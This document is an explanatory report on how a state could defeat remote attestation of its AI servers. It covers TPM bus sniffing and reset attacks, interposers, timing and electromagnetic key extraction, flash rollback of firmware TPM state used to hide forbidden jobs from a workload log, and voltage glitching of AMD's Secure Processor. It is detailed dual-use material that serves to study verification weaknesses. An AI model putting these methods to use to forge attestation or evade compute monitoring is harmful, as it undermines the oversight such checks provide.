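# Physical and side-channel attacks on TPMs and trusted execution environments by states

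## How a computer signs a statement about its own software

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party a signed report of the software it has loaded. A security component produces the report, so the distant party does not have to rely on the software to report on itself. In many machines, this component is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), either a separate chip or firmware inside the processor, which stores keys and signs records of the software the computer has started. Many server processors also have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected mode meant to keep a program's code and data safe from the rest of the machine and from the company that operates it. Cloud customers use attestation to check servers they rent. Some researchers now propose using it for the harder task of checking what a government does with its AI computing.

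In that use, a state (the prover) gives an inspector (the verifier) a signed log of what its AI servers ran. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an entry that might record that a certain server produced certain outputs at a certain time, and which model and input it used. Hashes replace the raw data, so the verifier does not have to read anyone's prompts. The verifier needs the entries to be accurate, the workloads to be permitted, and the log to be complete. A trustworthy signature from inside each server would help a great deal with accuracy, but the prover keeps the servers in its own buildings and can physically open them.

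### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function, written H here, turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one byte gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a file that produces a given number. An inspector who holds the hash of an approved program can therefore recognize that program without keeping a copy.

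A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot make one. The verifier also has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a better-known party, that a public key belongs to, for example, a particular chip. That party may need a certificate too, and the chain continues until it reaches a root key that the verifier already holds. In attestation, the root key belongs to the chip's maker. The technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) advises verifiers to keep their own copy of AMD's root key, since someone on the network could substitute a fake if verifiers downloaded the key for each check.

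The mathematics of signing does not tie a private key to a particular chip. Anyone who copies the key out of the chip can sign with it on a laptop, and the signatures will still verify against the chip's certificate.

### Measured boot and the quote

A server starts in stages. Code in read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system (the kernel), and only then do applications run. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before passing control to it, and sends the hash to the TPM. Such a hash is a measurement. The TPM folds it into one of its registers by an operation called extension, which Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, write with SHA-256 as the hash function:

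new = H(old || measurement)

The two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing. Take a register that starts at zero, firmware with hash m₁ and a bootloader with hash m₂. Two extensions give

r₁ = H(0 || m₁)

r₂ = H(r₁ || m₂)

and the register now holds only r₂. A verifier who knows the approved firmware and bootloader can compute r₂ independently and compare.

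If the prover swaps in an altered bootloader with hash m₂′, the register ends at r₂′ = H(r₁ || m₂′). To hide the change, the prover's software would have to bring the register back to r₂, but software can only extend the register, not write a chosen value to it. It would need to find some x for which H(r₂′ || x) equals r₂, which would require inverting the hash function. Loading the right components in the wrong order fails for the same reason. A restart clears the register, but measurement then starts again from the first stage.

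A TPM never examines the software itself. It hashes whatever values the processor sends, so the result is only as trustworthy as the first code to run, which nothing has measured, and the connection that carries the values to the TPM.

A TPM reports its registers to a remote verifier by producing a quote, which is a signed message containing a nonce (a random number the verifier has just picked) and a digest of the chosen registers. The TPM signs with an attestation key that it is designed never to release, and a certificate from its maker lets the verifier tell a real TPM from a software imitation. The nonce stops a compromised machine from replaying a quote it saved when it was clean. In Gedela and Yaswanth's system, each nonce expires after 30 seconds, and their test machine took about two seconds to produce a quote.

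A valid quote shows only that something holding the attestation key signed those register values after the verifier chose the nonce. To conclude that the machine started the software whose hashes it expects, the verifier must also assume that the key has never left a genuine TPM and that every stage measured the next one properly. Physical attacks target these two assumptions rather than the cryptography.

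Even a genuine quote can miss changes made to a program after it loads. Gedela and Yaswanth built a system to keep cheaters out of online games on Linux. They tested it with 500 sessions in which they had swapped a program, cut or padded the log of loaded software, replayed an old quote, or imitated a TPM in software. Their server rejected all 500. It did not detect two further attacks, which wrote code into the memory of a running game, because the system measures files only when they load.

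### The hash-chained log

A TPM register holds only one small value, and a verifier usually wants more detail, so Linux can also keep a measurement log. Whenever a program or shared library loads, the kernel hashes the file, adds a line to the log, and extends a TPM register with the measurement. The log is in ordinary memory, where an administrator could edit it, but the verifier can detect a change such as a missing line by replaying the listed measurements through the extension formula and comparing the result with the register value in the quote.

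A hash-chained log applies the same idea to any series of records, including records of AI workloads. Each entry carries a hash that covers the entry before it:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ || entryₙ)

Anyone who holds the latest value, the head of the chain, can detect a change to any earlier entry, since the change would alter every hash after it. But the chain doesn't show that the entries are true, because a few lines of code can build a consistent chain over a year of invented workloads. The head therefore needs a signature from a key the prover cannot use freely. Preferably, the verifier would receive a series of such signatures during the year, since a nonce in the last quote shows when that quote was made but not when the prover wrote the entries it covers.

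Intel and AMD TEEs have a convenient place to attach such a log. An AMD report, for example, has a 64-byte field that the protected software can fill with any data. Asad and colleagues explain that software can commit to a longer document by putting its hash in this field. Approved logging software could hash the verifier's nonce together with the head of the chain and request a report that includes the result. The verifier would then have one signature covering the identity of the logging software, the state of the log and the time of the request.

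### Who measures, and where the key lives

With a TPM, the verifier has to judge everything that started on the machine. With a TEE, the verifier has to judge only one protected program or virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one), which the TEE is designed to protect from the rest of the server's software. That includes the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines and could otherwise read all their memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. AI servers do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), and some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own attestation keys. In one commercial design that Gloria Z describes, a start-up program inside the protected virtual machine collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the report that the processor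 signs. In such a system, a false signature from the processor would also undermine the evidence about the GPUs.

AMD's arrangement is simpler. The AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM core on the same piece of silicon as the main cores, starts before they do and runs its own firmware. When the hypervisor requests a protected virtual machine, the Secure Processor loads the initial memory page by page and computes a launch digest. For each page, it hashes together the previous digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. This is register extension with more fields, so loading the same pages at different addresses or in a different order produces a different digest. The Secure Processor signs the finished report with the VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key), which it derives from a secret in the chip and its firmware version. AMD's root key certifies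 an intermediate key for each processor family, and that key certifies each chip's VCEK.

Intel splits the work among more parts. For SGX, the processor hashes an enclave's contents as they load. For TDX, the hardware does the measuring together with the TDX module, a piece of Intel software that manages the protected virtual machines. The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for these reports, has separate fields for the measurement of the module and for the initial contents of the virtual machine. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, the virtual machine then passes the hardware's report to the TD Quoting Enclave, which checks that the report came from the same host and signs it to produce the quote. The TD Quoting Enclave is an SGX enclave, so a server cannot produce TDX quotes with SGX switched off.

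The Quoting Enclave generates its own attestation key. A second Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, certifies that key by signing a statement about it with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is specific to the machine. By Intel's definition, only enclaves that Intel has signed can access the PCK. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK once the owner has registered the machine, and replacing a processor requires a new registration. The certificate chains through an intermediate Intel key to the Intel root. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, documentation from a company that builds on SGX, adds that each PCK is derived from a root secret inside the processor, and that Intel keeps a copy of that secret.

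| | What it covers | Who measures | Key that signs the quote | Where that key works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | The boot stages, and later programs if the system logs them | Each stage measures the next; the TPM accumulates the hashes | The TPM's attestation key | Inside the TPM |
| SGX | One enclave | The processor | An attestation key that the PCK vouches for | In the Quoting Enclave, on the main cores and in encrypted main memory |
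| TDX | One virtual machine | The processor and Intel's TDX module | An attestation key that the PCK vouches for | In the TD Quoting Enclave, on the main cores and in encrypted main memory |
| SEV-SNP | One virtual machine | The AMD Secure Processor | The VCEK | Inside the Secure Processor |

The last column matters most for physical attacks. An enclave is a program that runs on the main cores and, like other programs, keeps data in main memory, which is on separate chips connected to the processor by wires. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on memory protection, explains that data is unencrypted inside the processor and that an encryption engine encrypts it on the way out. The values Intel's own signing code uses can therefore travel across the circuit board in encrypted form, where anyone who attaches instruments to the wires can capture them. The encryption is also deterministic, meaning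 that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. AMD's signing key stays with the Secure Processor, and intercepting traffic on the memory wires does not reach it in the same way.

The attacks on record follow this division. In *TEE.fail*, an attack published in October 2025, researchers read the traffic to DDR5 memory, the current server type. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), this probing yielded the complete PCK on Intel TDX, while on SEV-SNP it reopened a side channel (an indirect leak) on the protected virtual machines' data. The paper itself reports extracting the secret behind the VCEK on AMD's EPYC Milan processors through a chain of flaws in and around the Secure Processor.

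Those two outcomes on the memory wires differ greatly in how useful they are to a state. A state that steals a signing key can sign any statement, on any computer, for as long as the verifier accepts the certificate. Tricking a genuine chip into signing a false measurement also produces a valid quote, but the attacker still needs that chip and needs the trick to keep working. Reading a protected program's data destroys the secrecy that a cloud customer pays for, but it does little for a state that wants to deceive an inspector, because the data is mostly the state's own. The exception is a program that holds a signing key for the log in its memory, because reading its data reveals the key.

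### The inspected state as adversary

Security engineers judge a design against a stated adversary, which for attestation is usually a dishonest or hacked cloud operator. An AI agreement has to assume a stronger one. The inspected state owns the machines and controls all the software on them, including the hypervisor and whatever firmware the chip will accept. It can buy more processors of the same model and destroy them while learning how to attack them. It has laboratories, specialists and no deadline, so its engineers can spend a year on a method, use it before any inspector arrives, and reassemble the machine. Gloria Z also distinguishes an operator who wants to cut corners commercially from a nation-state that wants to train models covertly, and adds that the state may have leverage over hardware vendors. That leverage would make physical attacks unnecessary, because the manufacturer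 could certify a false key.

Intel and AMD state in their own documents that they do not promise protection against this adversary. AMD (2020), in the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, wrote that the technology can block some offline attacks, such as analysis of memory chips removed from a machine. It put attacks on the memory wires of a running machine out of scope because they "are very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources". AMD kept to that position after the *TEE.fail* team reported its results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, a bulletin of 28 October 2025, announced no plans for mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin about an attack that requires access to the motherboard, gives the same reason.

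Intel responded the same day in *TEE.fail* (2025), writing that the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Its 2026 technical paper explains the exclusion more exactly. For software attacks, Intel lists memory as having secrecy, integrity (nobody has altered the data) and protection against replay (nobody has put back an old copy). For physical attacks, it lists secrecy as "partial", protection against replay as absent, and integrity as absent in one operating mode and partial in the other. A note limits "partial" secrecy to protection against adversaries who see the encrypted data only once and not while it is changing. That does not cover a state with its own instruments on a running server, which can keep watching the data as it changes.

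The exclusion may be narrowing on new hardware. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" as a feature of its EPYC 9006 processors, but it plans no mitigation of the *TEE.fail* attack for servers already in data centers.

Security experts disagree about whether it is reasonable to exclude physical attacks. Asad and colleagues hold that the recent hardware attacks "confirm rather than refute" that decision, since they require specialized equipment and possession of the running machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected in response to the same results that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves are supposed to handle. AMD's argument that such attacks are complex is certainly weaker now, given that *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes one circuit board for intercepting DDR4 traffic as low-cost. Whether the exclusion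 is reasonable also depends on who is relying on the chip.

A cloud customer can often accept the exclusion of physical attacks. The primer by Asad and colleagues points out that, oddly, the design treats the company that runs the hypervisor as hostile but trusts the company that houses the hardware, and these are typically the same company. This is less strange for a commercial provider than it sounds. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely cannot touch the memory wires, and an employee who can touch them works among locked cages and cameras, where somebody would notice a missing machine. The provider itself has many customers to lose and rarely much to gain from one customer's data. The customer also wrote or chose the protected software, so the software serves the customer's interests.

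An arms-control verifier has none of those supports. The prover owns the cages and cameras and employs the staff. It also runs the protected workload and has a motive to misreport it, and no one in the building loses anything if the chip signs a false statement. A customer mainly wants secrecy for its own machines and is unharmed when someone breaks into a stranger's, but a verifier loses if even a small share of the machines carry false records. Gloria Z gives the example of a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1% of them, or 100 GPUs, were left out of the accounts, they would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. At eight GPUs to a server, a common arrangement, the state would need convincing false records for thirteen machines.

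## Attacks on the TPM chip and the wires that connect it

A separate TPM is a small chip on the motherboard or on a plug-in card. It exchanges messages with the processor over a bus, a set of copper lines that anyone can reach once the case is open. *TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) points out that manufacturers worked hard to protect the inside of these chips, but that they and the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, left the bus open to cheap attacks. Johannes Winter and Kurt Dietrich had made the same observation in earlier work on hijacking the Low Pin Count (LPC) bus, a common connection between a TPM and a PC. The bus is therefore a better target than the chip for a state that wants to create a false record.

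### Listening to the bus

Most public experiments in listening to the bus have targeted disk encryption, because thieves steal laptops. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, relies on sealing. The TPM encrypts the disk key so that only the same TPM can decrypt it, and releases the key only while its registers hold the values of an approved startup. In BitLocker's default configuration, the owner types nothing before Windows loads. The machine starts its usual software, the registers reach the expected values, and the TPM sends the disk key to the processor unencrypted, so an attacker recording the bus at that moment can capture it.

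Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes how Denis Andzakovic did this on two machines, an HP laptop with an older TPM 1.2 and a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 with a TPM 2.0. On the Surface, Andzakovic captured the key with a programmable circuit board costing about NZ$40, but wrecked an already faulty screen getting to the chip. Microsoft replied that it knew of the behavior and that customers who worried about it should require a PIN at startup. Henri Nurmi of the security company WithSecure later examined the same kind of capture on the SPI bus, another common TPM connection.

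Hackaday's *Beating BitLocker in 43 Seconds* (2024) reports that a researcher known as stacksmashing cut the time needed to beat BitLocker to 43 seconds, using less than $10 of hardware. The laptop was about ten years old. The 43 seconds exclude the time stacksmashing spent designing a probe to fit unused connector pads on the motherboard. A state attacking thousands of identical servers would only have to do this preparation once.

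None of these recordings contains the TPM's signing key. The TPM returns a sealed secret when software requests it, but it computes a quote's signature internally and returns only the signed message. A state that recorded the TPM bus on its own machine for a year would collect genuine quotes, each tied to a nonce that the verifier will not use again.

The disk key doesn't help the state either, because the state owns the disk. Listening to the bus would help the state if the log's designers had sealed the log's signing key in the TPM and had software fetch it at each startup. The state could then copy the key from the bus and sign log entries on any machine. Designers can avoid this by having the TPM do the signing.

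### Resetting the TPM

Kauer's *OSLO* (2007) states that a verifier can trust a chain of hashes if nobody can replace the first code that runs after a reset, nobody can reset the registers without handing control back to that code, and every program is hashed before it runs. Kauer found real systems that broke each condition. Every publicly available bootloader with TPM support ran some code it had not hashed, or failed to record the hash. One loaded the kernel twice, first to run it and then to measure it, so an attacker who controlled the disk could supply different data the second time. On an HP business notebook, changing a single bit in the firmware stopped all measurements during early startup and left the TPM in its power-on state.

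The attack on the second condition has lasted longest. A TPM clears its registers when it receives a reset signal, and the standard assumes that the whole computer restarts at the same time. Kauer showed that an attacker can force the reset line on the bus to reset the TPM alone while the computer keeps running.

Take the example from the measured boot described earlier. The state has started an altered bootloader, and the register honestly holds r₂′. Someone resets the TPM, and the register returns to zero. The state's software, still running, now extends the register with m₁ and m₂, the hashes of the approved firmware and bootloader:

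H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) = r₂

The attacker has restarted the hash chain with the right inputs, which are listed in the measurement log of an honest startup, so there is no need to invert the hash function. When the verifier's nonce arrives, the TPM signs r₂ with its real key. The quote is fresh and the certificate is valid, but the statement about the software is false. The forgery can continue after startup, because the state's own kernel now controls which programs appear in the log and can extend the register to match.

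The reset can still work on TPM 2.0. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) performed it in about ten minutes on a desktop motherboard and a Lenovo ThinkPad T480, both with Infineon TPMs. On the laptop, they only had to take off the bottom cover. They then booted Linux from a USB stick and replayed the measurements of a normal Windows startup. They could not replay one log entry, which records the certificate that approved the bootloader, because Linux uses a different certificate. Instead, they worked out how the firmware computes that entry and calculated the Windows value themselves.

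The target was again the BitLocker key and not a quote, but the result applies to quotes too, because the TPM released the key only because its registers matched those of an honest Windows startup, and a quote reports the same registers. The later paper, *Not Discrete Enough* (2026), reports that the attack also works on LUKS, the standard disk encryption on Linux, and argues that it would expose other secrets sealed to an approved startup, such as VPN keys.

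On some machines, the attacker does not have to touch the TPM. *TPM GPIO fail* describes resetting a separate TPM from software on Intel platforms, and attributes this to poor firmware from computer manufacturers. In *A Bad Dream*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2018) found that they could reset and forge the registers by abusing the power management functions that put a computer to sleep and wake it.

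Kauer's proposed remedy is a special processor instruction that starts a new measurement without restarting the machine. The instruction clears one register to zero, sends the TPM the hash of a small loader program, and immediately runs that loader. An ordinary reset leaves this register at a different value, so an attacker who only pulls the reset line cannot reproduce the result. However, the TPM recognizes the instruction by special signals on the bus, which are a weak basis for trust when the prover controls the bus.

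### Controlling the bus

Boone's device, also called TPM Genie, is an interposer that sits between the processor and the TPM and can pass on, block or rewrite any message. When the processor sends the hash of an altered program, the interposer substitutes the hash of the approved one, and the TPM extends its register with the substitute. The attack requires no reset, and the false record builds up from the start of boot. Boone's slides on *TPM Genie* put the cost at less than $50. Where the TPM is on a plug-in card, Boone estimates that a practiced attacker could fit the interposer in seconds.

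Boone used the same position to choose the "random" numbers that the computer received from its TPM, which weakens any key the computer makes from them. An attacker in that position could also send malformed replies to exploit bugs in the software that communicates with the TPM. Boone's team found more than 30 such bugs in the Linux kernel and in widely used startup software, and used one to crash Linux. A hostile state gains little from these bugs, because it already controls that software.

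The 2018 device worked only on I²C, a slow bus that is less common in servers, and Boone listed TPM 2.0 and faster buses as future work. Speed no longer looks like a serious obstacle, because in 2026 researchers built an interposer for a different chip (described below) that rewrote selected traffic on a fast SPI bus, using a microcontroller that costs about $5.

An interposer can also imitate the signals that protect Kauer's extra register. Under the TPM standard, each command is labelled with the privilege level of the code that issued it, and the TPM accepts some commands only at certain levels. Boone notes that these labels give very little protection, because a device on the bus can alter existing commands or issue its own. Boone did not demonstrate a forged fresh start of this kind, but the argument applies to any type of register.

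Replacing the TPM works less well. Boone considers a full emulator, a device that behaves like a TPM but that the attacker controls, and expects that the computer's own software might never detect it. A remote verifier would detect it because the emulator has no certified key, but a genuine TPM that has received false hashes would pass the same check. Gedela and Yaswanth state that attacks on the bus are out of scope for their anti-cheat system.

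A state could go further and move a TPM to a test bench, where a small computer sends it whatever measurements the state chooses. The TPM's certificate shows that the chip is genuine but does not by itself identify the server the chip is attached to.

### What encrypted sessions fix

TPM 2.0 offers encrypted sessions. The processor and the TPM first agree on a shared secret. Each then adds an HMAC to its messages, which is a check value that only someone with the secret can compute. Fresh random numbers in the messages reveal replays. The session can also encrypt the sensitive part of a message. Used properly, these sessions stop an eavesdropper from reading a disk key and an interposer from swapping one hash for another.

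Much software has not used this encryption. Andzakovic found that Windows did not turn it on, and Bureau Veritas' *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* found the same in practice for the Linux disk-encryption tools it examined. The standard makes sessions optional for the command that extends a register, and in the code Boone reviewed, developers had generally skipped them wherever they could. When setting up a session, the processor must also verify that the public key it uses belongs to the TPM, or an interposer can offer its own key and read everything. A manufacturer's certificate would allow that check, but Boone found no driver software that checked one. *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security* was a 2018 proposal to protect the Linux kernel's TPM traffic from eavesdropping and alteration.

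Better software would close these gaps for a company worried about a thief or a rogue technician, but it does much less against an inspected state that owns the machine. An encrypted session protects two honest parties from someone between them, and here the state controls one of the parties. It can reset the TPM, open a correctly encrypted session from its own software, and send the approved hashes over it. Werling and colleagues therefore rate bus encryption as ineffective against their reset. They recommend a startup PIN, which stops a thief but not the state, because the state knows the PIN.

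The industry has begun to treat interposers in data centers as a separate problem. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft from May, describes a technique for protecting the bus between a processor and a separate TPM. The technique's value against a state depends on who controls the processor's end of the bus. To stop the owner, the secret at that end would have to be in hardware that the owner's software cannot use freely, and the TPM would have to refuse measurements after any reset that the processor did not share.

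### Taking the signing key out of the chip

A state that can make a genuine TPM sign false measurements may not need the TPM's key, but the key still has advantages. Without it, the state has to repeat a reset after every restart, or use an interposer that an inspector might find on opening the case. With the key, the state can leave the server untouched. Each TPM has its own key, though, so the thirteen servers in the earlier example would require thirteen extractions, and the state must not ruin any chip before it has that chip's key.

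The cheapest known method, TPM-FAIL (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2020), needed no instruments. It measured how long TPMs took to sign. The common elliptic-curve signature scheme, ECDSA, uses a new secret number for every signature, and anyone who learns enough about those numbers can calculate the private key. Intel's firmware TPM and a separate chip from STMicroelectronics signed slightly faster when the secret number began with zeros. The researchers collected many signatures, kept the fast ones, and combined what they revealed about the secret numbers to calculate the key. This took about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes on Intel's TPM, and fewer than 40,000 signatures on the STMicroelectronics chip. The team also recovered a key over a network by timing about 45,000 connections to a VPN server.

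The STMicroelectronics chip was certified at EAL4+ under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate products on a scale from EAL1 to EAL7. The plus sign marks requirements beyond those of EAL4. Certification at this level involves testing by specialists, yet ordinary software could measure the leak.

EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab published in 2024, exploited a similar flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. The time taken by one step of the signature, a modular inversion, depended on the secret number. Roche could not observe that variation from outside the chip, so he used a probe held close to it to record its electromagnetic radiation. The attack needed a few minutes with the opened device, equipment costing on the order of €10,000, and further computation afterward. Roche extracted a key from a YubiKey 5, a device for logging in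 to accounts, and showed that Infineon's Optiga TPMs, which the company markets as certified to EAL4+, had the same weakness. By Roche's count, the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

Both results depend on mistakes in particular implementations, which manufacturers can correct in new chips or firmware. A verifier could refuse TPMs from affected batches, but would not know to refuse those with a flaw that only the inspected state has found.

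In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky showed at a security conference how to open an Infineon SLE66 chip and extract its secrets. According to Boone's summary, Tarnovsky dissolved the packaging with acid, altered the circuitry with a focused ion beam (an instrument that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale), and tapped the chip's internal data lines with conductive needles. Tarnovsky said at the time that working out the method took about six months.

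Boone calls such attacks extremely slow, prohibitively expensive and impossible to transfer to other chips, but concedes that an attacker with physical access and unlimited resources will always win. The first judgment was fair for a company protecting laptops, but a state would need to spend the six months only once and could then repeat the method on every TPM of the same model. Each chip would still require delicate work, and newer chips have stronger defenses, so the 2010 figure is a poor guide to the effort needed today.

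### Restoring old state

A firmware TPM runs inside the processor package, so it has no exposed bus. Boone and Werling's group both prefer this arrangement as a defense against attacks on the wires. It is still vulnerable to other attacks, such as faulTPM, a voltage attack that extracts the stored secrets of AMD's firmware TPM. Its storage is also exposed, because it saves its keys and counters outside the processor, on the flash chip that holds the computer's firmware, while a separate TPM has its own protected memory.

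The processor encrypts this saved state and adds a check value, using keys specific to the machine. The owner cannot read or edit it, but can copy all of it and restore the copy later. The old copy passes every check of its contents because it was once genuine. The scheme lacks freshness, the guarantee that the processor reads the latest version.

In *Hello Again*, published in November, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested how well computers detect such a restoration. They copied the flash contents of nine machines, changed the TPM's state, for example by entering a wrong PIN, and wrote the old copy back. Seven machines detected the restoration and wiped the TPM's stored objects, so a verifier would find the expected keys missing. Two AMD desktops, one with a recent Zen 5 processor, accepted the old state. The attack on those two required only a flash chip programmer.

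Some of the machines that resisted have flash chips with replay-protected counters, which are supposed to only go up. When the processor saves new TPM state, it raises the counter and records the number inside the encrypted data. At the next startup, it compares the recorded number with the counter's current value, which the flash chip sends with an HMAC so that nobody can forge it. Old state contains an old number, so it should fail the comparison.

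The researchers defeated this in two ways. For both, they unsoldered the flash chip, attached it to an interposer, and put the interposer in the chip's place.

- **Blocking the increase.** On an HP laptop with an AMD processor, the interposer stopped the command that raises the counter and returned a false confirmation. The flash chip signs its answer when the processor asks for the number, but it does not sign the confirmation of an increase, and AMD's controller did not ask for the number afterward. The counter never moved, so the old state continued to match.
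- **Forging the number.** Flash chips from Winbond, the leading maker of this kind of memory, revealed the key for their HMACs when the researchers briefly lowered the supply voltage. The leak took about a second. On an Intel-based Framework laptop, the processor used the same key at every startup, so one leak let the interposer sign any number it liked from then on.

Counters on flash chips from all three manufacturers tested also returned to zero when increased past the highest 32-bit value. The researchers reached that point in about four weeks on a Winbond chip and six weeks on the others. Macronix, one of the manufacturers, replied that reaching it in normal use would take about 680 years. An attacker on a working machine would need the HMAC key to send that many increases, and anyone with that key has quicker methods of attack.

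The demonstrations involved guessing PINs. A TPM counts wrong guesses and locks itself after too many, but restoring old state wipes the count. The worst-case time to find a four-digit Windows login PIN fell from 69 days to 40 hours, and for a six-digit BitLocker PIN from 19 years to 20 days. The demonstrations did not extract an attestation key from any TPM. By publication, none of the manufacturers had committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although the researchers believe AMD could stop the blocked increases with a firmware update.

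A log of AI workloads could depend on the same kind of counter. Suppose approved logging software raises a counter in the firmware TPM for each job and writes the number into the log entry. When the counter reads 500, the state can copy the flash chip and the log, then run sixty forbidden jobs, which the software correctly records as 501 to 560. The state then shuts the machine down, restores both copies, and runs sixty harmless jobs under the same numbers. A verifier would see every number from 1 to 560 and conclude that no entry is missing, even though the forbidden jobs are gone from the log. This attack works even if the TPM's key is safe, its measurements are correct, and the logging software works properly.

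Nobody has published this attack on a workload log, and the nine test machines were laptops, desktops and small desktop boards, not servers. The same method should still work on any counter the firmware TPM saves this way. Separate TPMs avoid this weakness because they store their own state, but their bus is exposed.

The series of signatures suggested earlier would limit how much of the log the state could rewrite. If the verifier already holds a signed log head from when the counter stood at 540, the state cannot go back to 500 and present a different entry 540 without contradicting that log head. The state could rewrite at most the last hour if the verifier received hourly quotes, but the whole year if it received only one quote at the end of the year.

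## Voltage faults and the extraction of AMD's attestation secrets

AMD's firmware TPM and the code that signs SEV-SNP reports both run on the AMD Secure Processor, which is inside the processor package, so nobody can read their secrets by tapping a wire. But the Secure Processor draws its power from the motherboard, which the server's owner controls. In 2021, researchers used the power supply to make the Secure Processor run their own program, and such a program can access the secrets from which AMD derives its attestation keys. In 2026, two other researchers accessed the most valuable of those secrets using only software.

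### Why a drop in voltage defeats a check

A processor works in steps set by a clock. During each step, signals pass through chains of transistors and must settle before the next tick, when the processor stores the result. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if the voltage dips for an instant, some signals arrive late and the processor stores a wrong value. It may flip a bit, or garble or skip an instruction, and then continue normally once the voltage recovers. If the dip is too deep, the processor crashes.

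Engineers call a deliberate dip of this kind a glitch, and glitching is the most common form of fault injection. Most glitches do nothing useful for the attacker. But a security check usually depends on one decision, such as whether two hashes match, and an error at that moment can make the processor accept something it should have rejected. The attacker doesn't have to break the hash function, because the processor continues as if the two different hashes were equal.

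Any single glitch is unlikely to produce exactly the right error. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the average number of tries needed. The attacker always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start, so

E = 1 + (1 − p)E

which gives E = 1/p.

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) measured p, the probability that a single try succeeds, on three AMD server processors. On the newest, a Zen 3 model, 6 of 4,653 tries succeeded after they refined their timing. That makes p about 0.00129, so the attack needs about 776 tries on average. Each try took 3.14 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the machine to reset, so 776 tries take about 41 minutes. The probability that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 1% after about 3,570 tries, or a little over three hours.

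A success rate of about one in 800 doesn't stop the attack, because a failed glitch only freezes the machine, and the attacker's equipment restarts it automatically. The same rate would protect a bank card, which locks after a few wrong PINs. Buhren and Krachenfels made 486,695 attempts on the Zen 3 processor in all, equivalent to nearly 18 days of continuous trying. Somebody might notice a rented server restarting hundreds of times, but a state can run the attack unobserved in its own laboratory before inspections begin.

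### The 2021 attack on the Secure Processor

When the Secure Processor starts, it first runs code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. This code loads a public key from the flash chip that holds the computer's firmware and compares the key's hash with a value stored in the ROM. If they match, the key must be AMD's, and the Secure Processor uses it to check the signatures on the firmware it loads next, so all the later checks depend on this comparison.

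Buhren and Krachenfels replaced AMD's public key on the flash chip with their own, signed their own program with the matching private key, and glitched the comparison. Whenever the Secure Processor wrongly accepted the key, it also accepted the program as AMD's. They didn't need to know how the ROM code worked. To find out when the comparison happened, they recorded traffic to the flash chip during a normal startup and during one with a single bit of the key changed. With the altered key, the traffic stopped after the key was loaded and never resumed, so the comparison had to happen in the pause after loading.

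Causing the dip was also fairly simple. A modern processor constantly sends commands over a set of wires to a voltage regulator on the motherboard, setting how much voltage it supplies. The regulator carries out any command that arrives on those wires, so the researchers connected a microcontroller, a small programmable computer, to send their own. The microcontroller cost about $30 and the device for rewriting the flash chip about $12, not counting the server and a few small parts.

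| Processor | Successes, including the search for good timing | Successes with refined timing | Rate with refined timing | Average tries needed (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 (Zen 1) | 144 of 110,382 | 36 of 18,309 | 0.197% | 509 |
| EPYC 7272 (Zen 2) | 17 of 15,459 | 6 of 3,467 | 0.173% | 578 |
| EPYC 72F3 (Zen 3) | 170 of 486,695 | 6 of 4,653 | 0.129% | 776 |

The simple formula fits these results only roughly. At 3.14 seconds per attempt, it predicts waits of 27 minutes on Zen 1 and 41 on Zen 3, while Buhren and Krachenfels report averages of 13.5 and 46.5 minutes. They caution that the successes were unevenly spread over time, so the rates cannot give a reliable worst case. Preparation took longer than the attack, since each processor needed about 30 minutes of manual work and then an automated search, which found a first success in less than six hours. These differences matter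 little to a state with months to spare.

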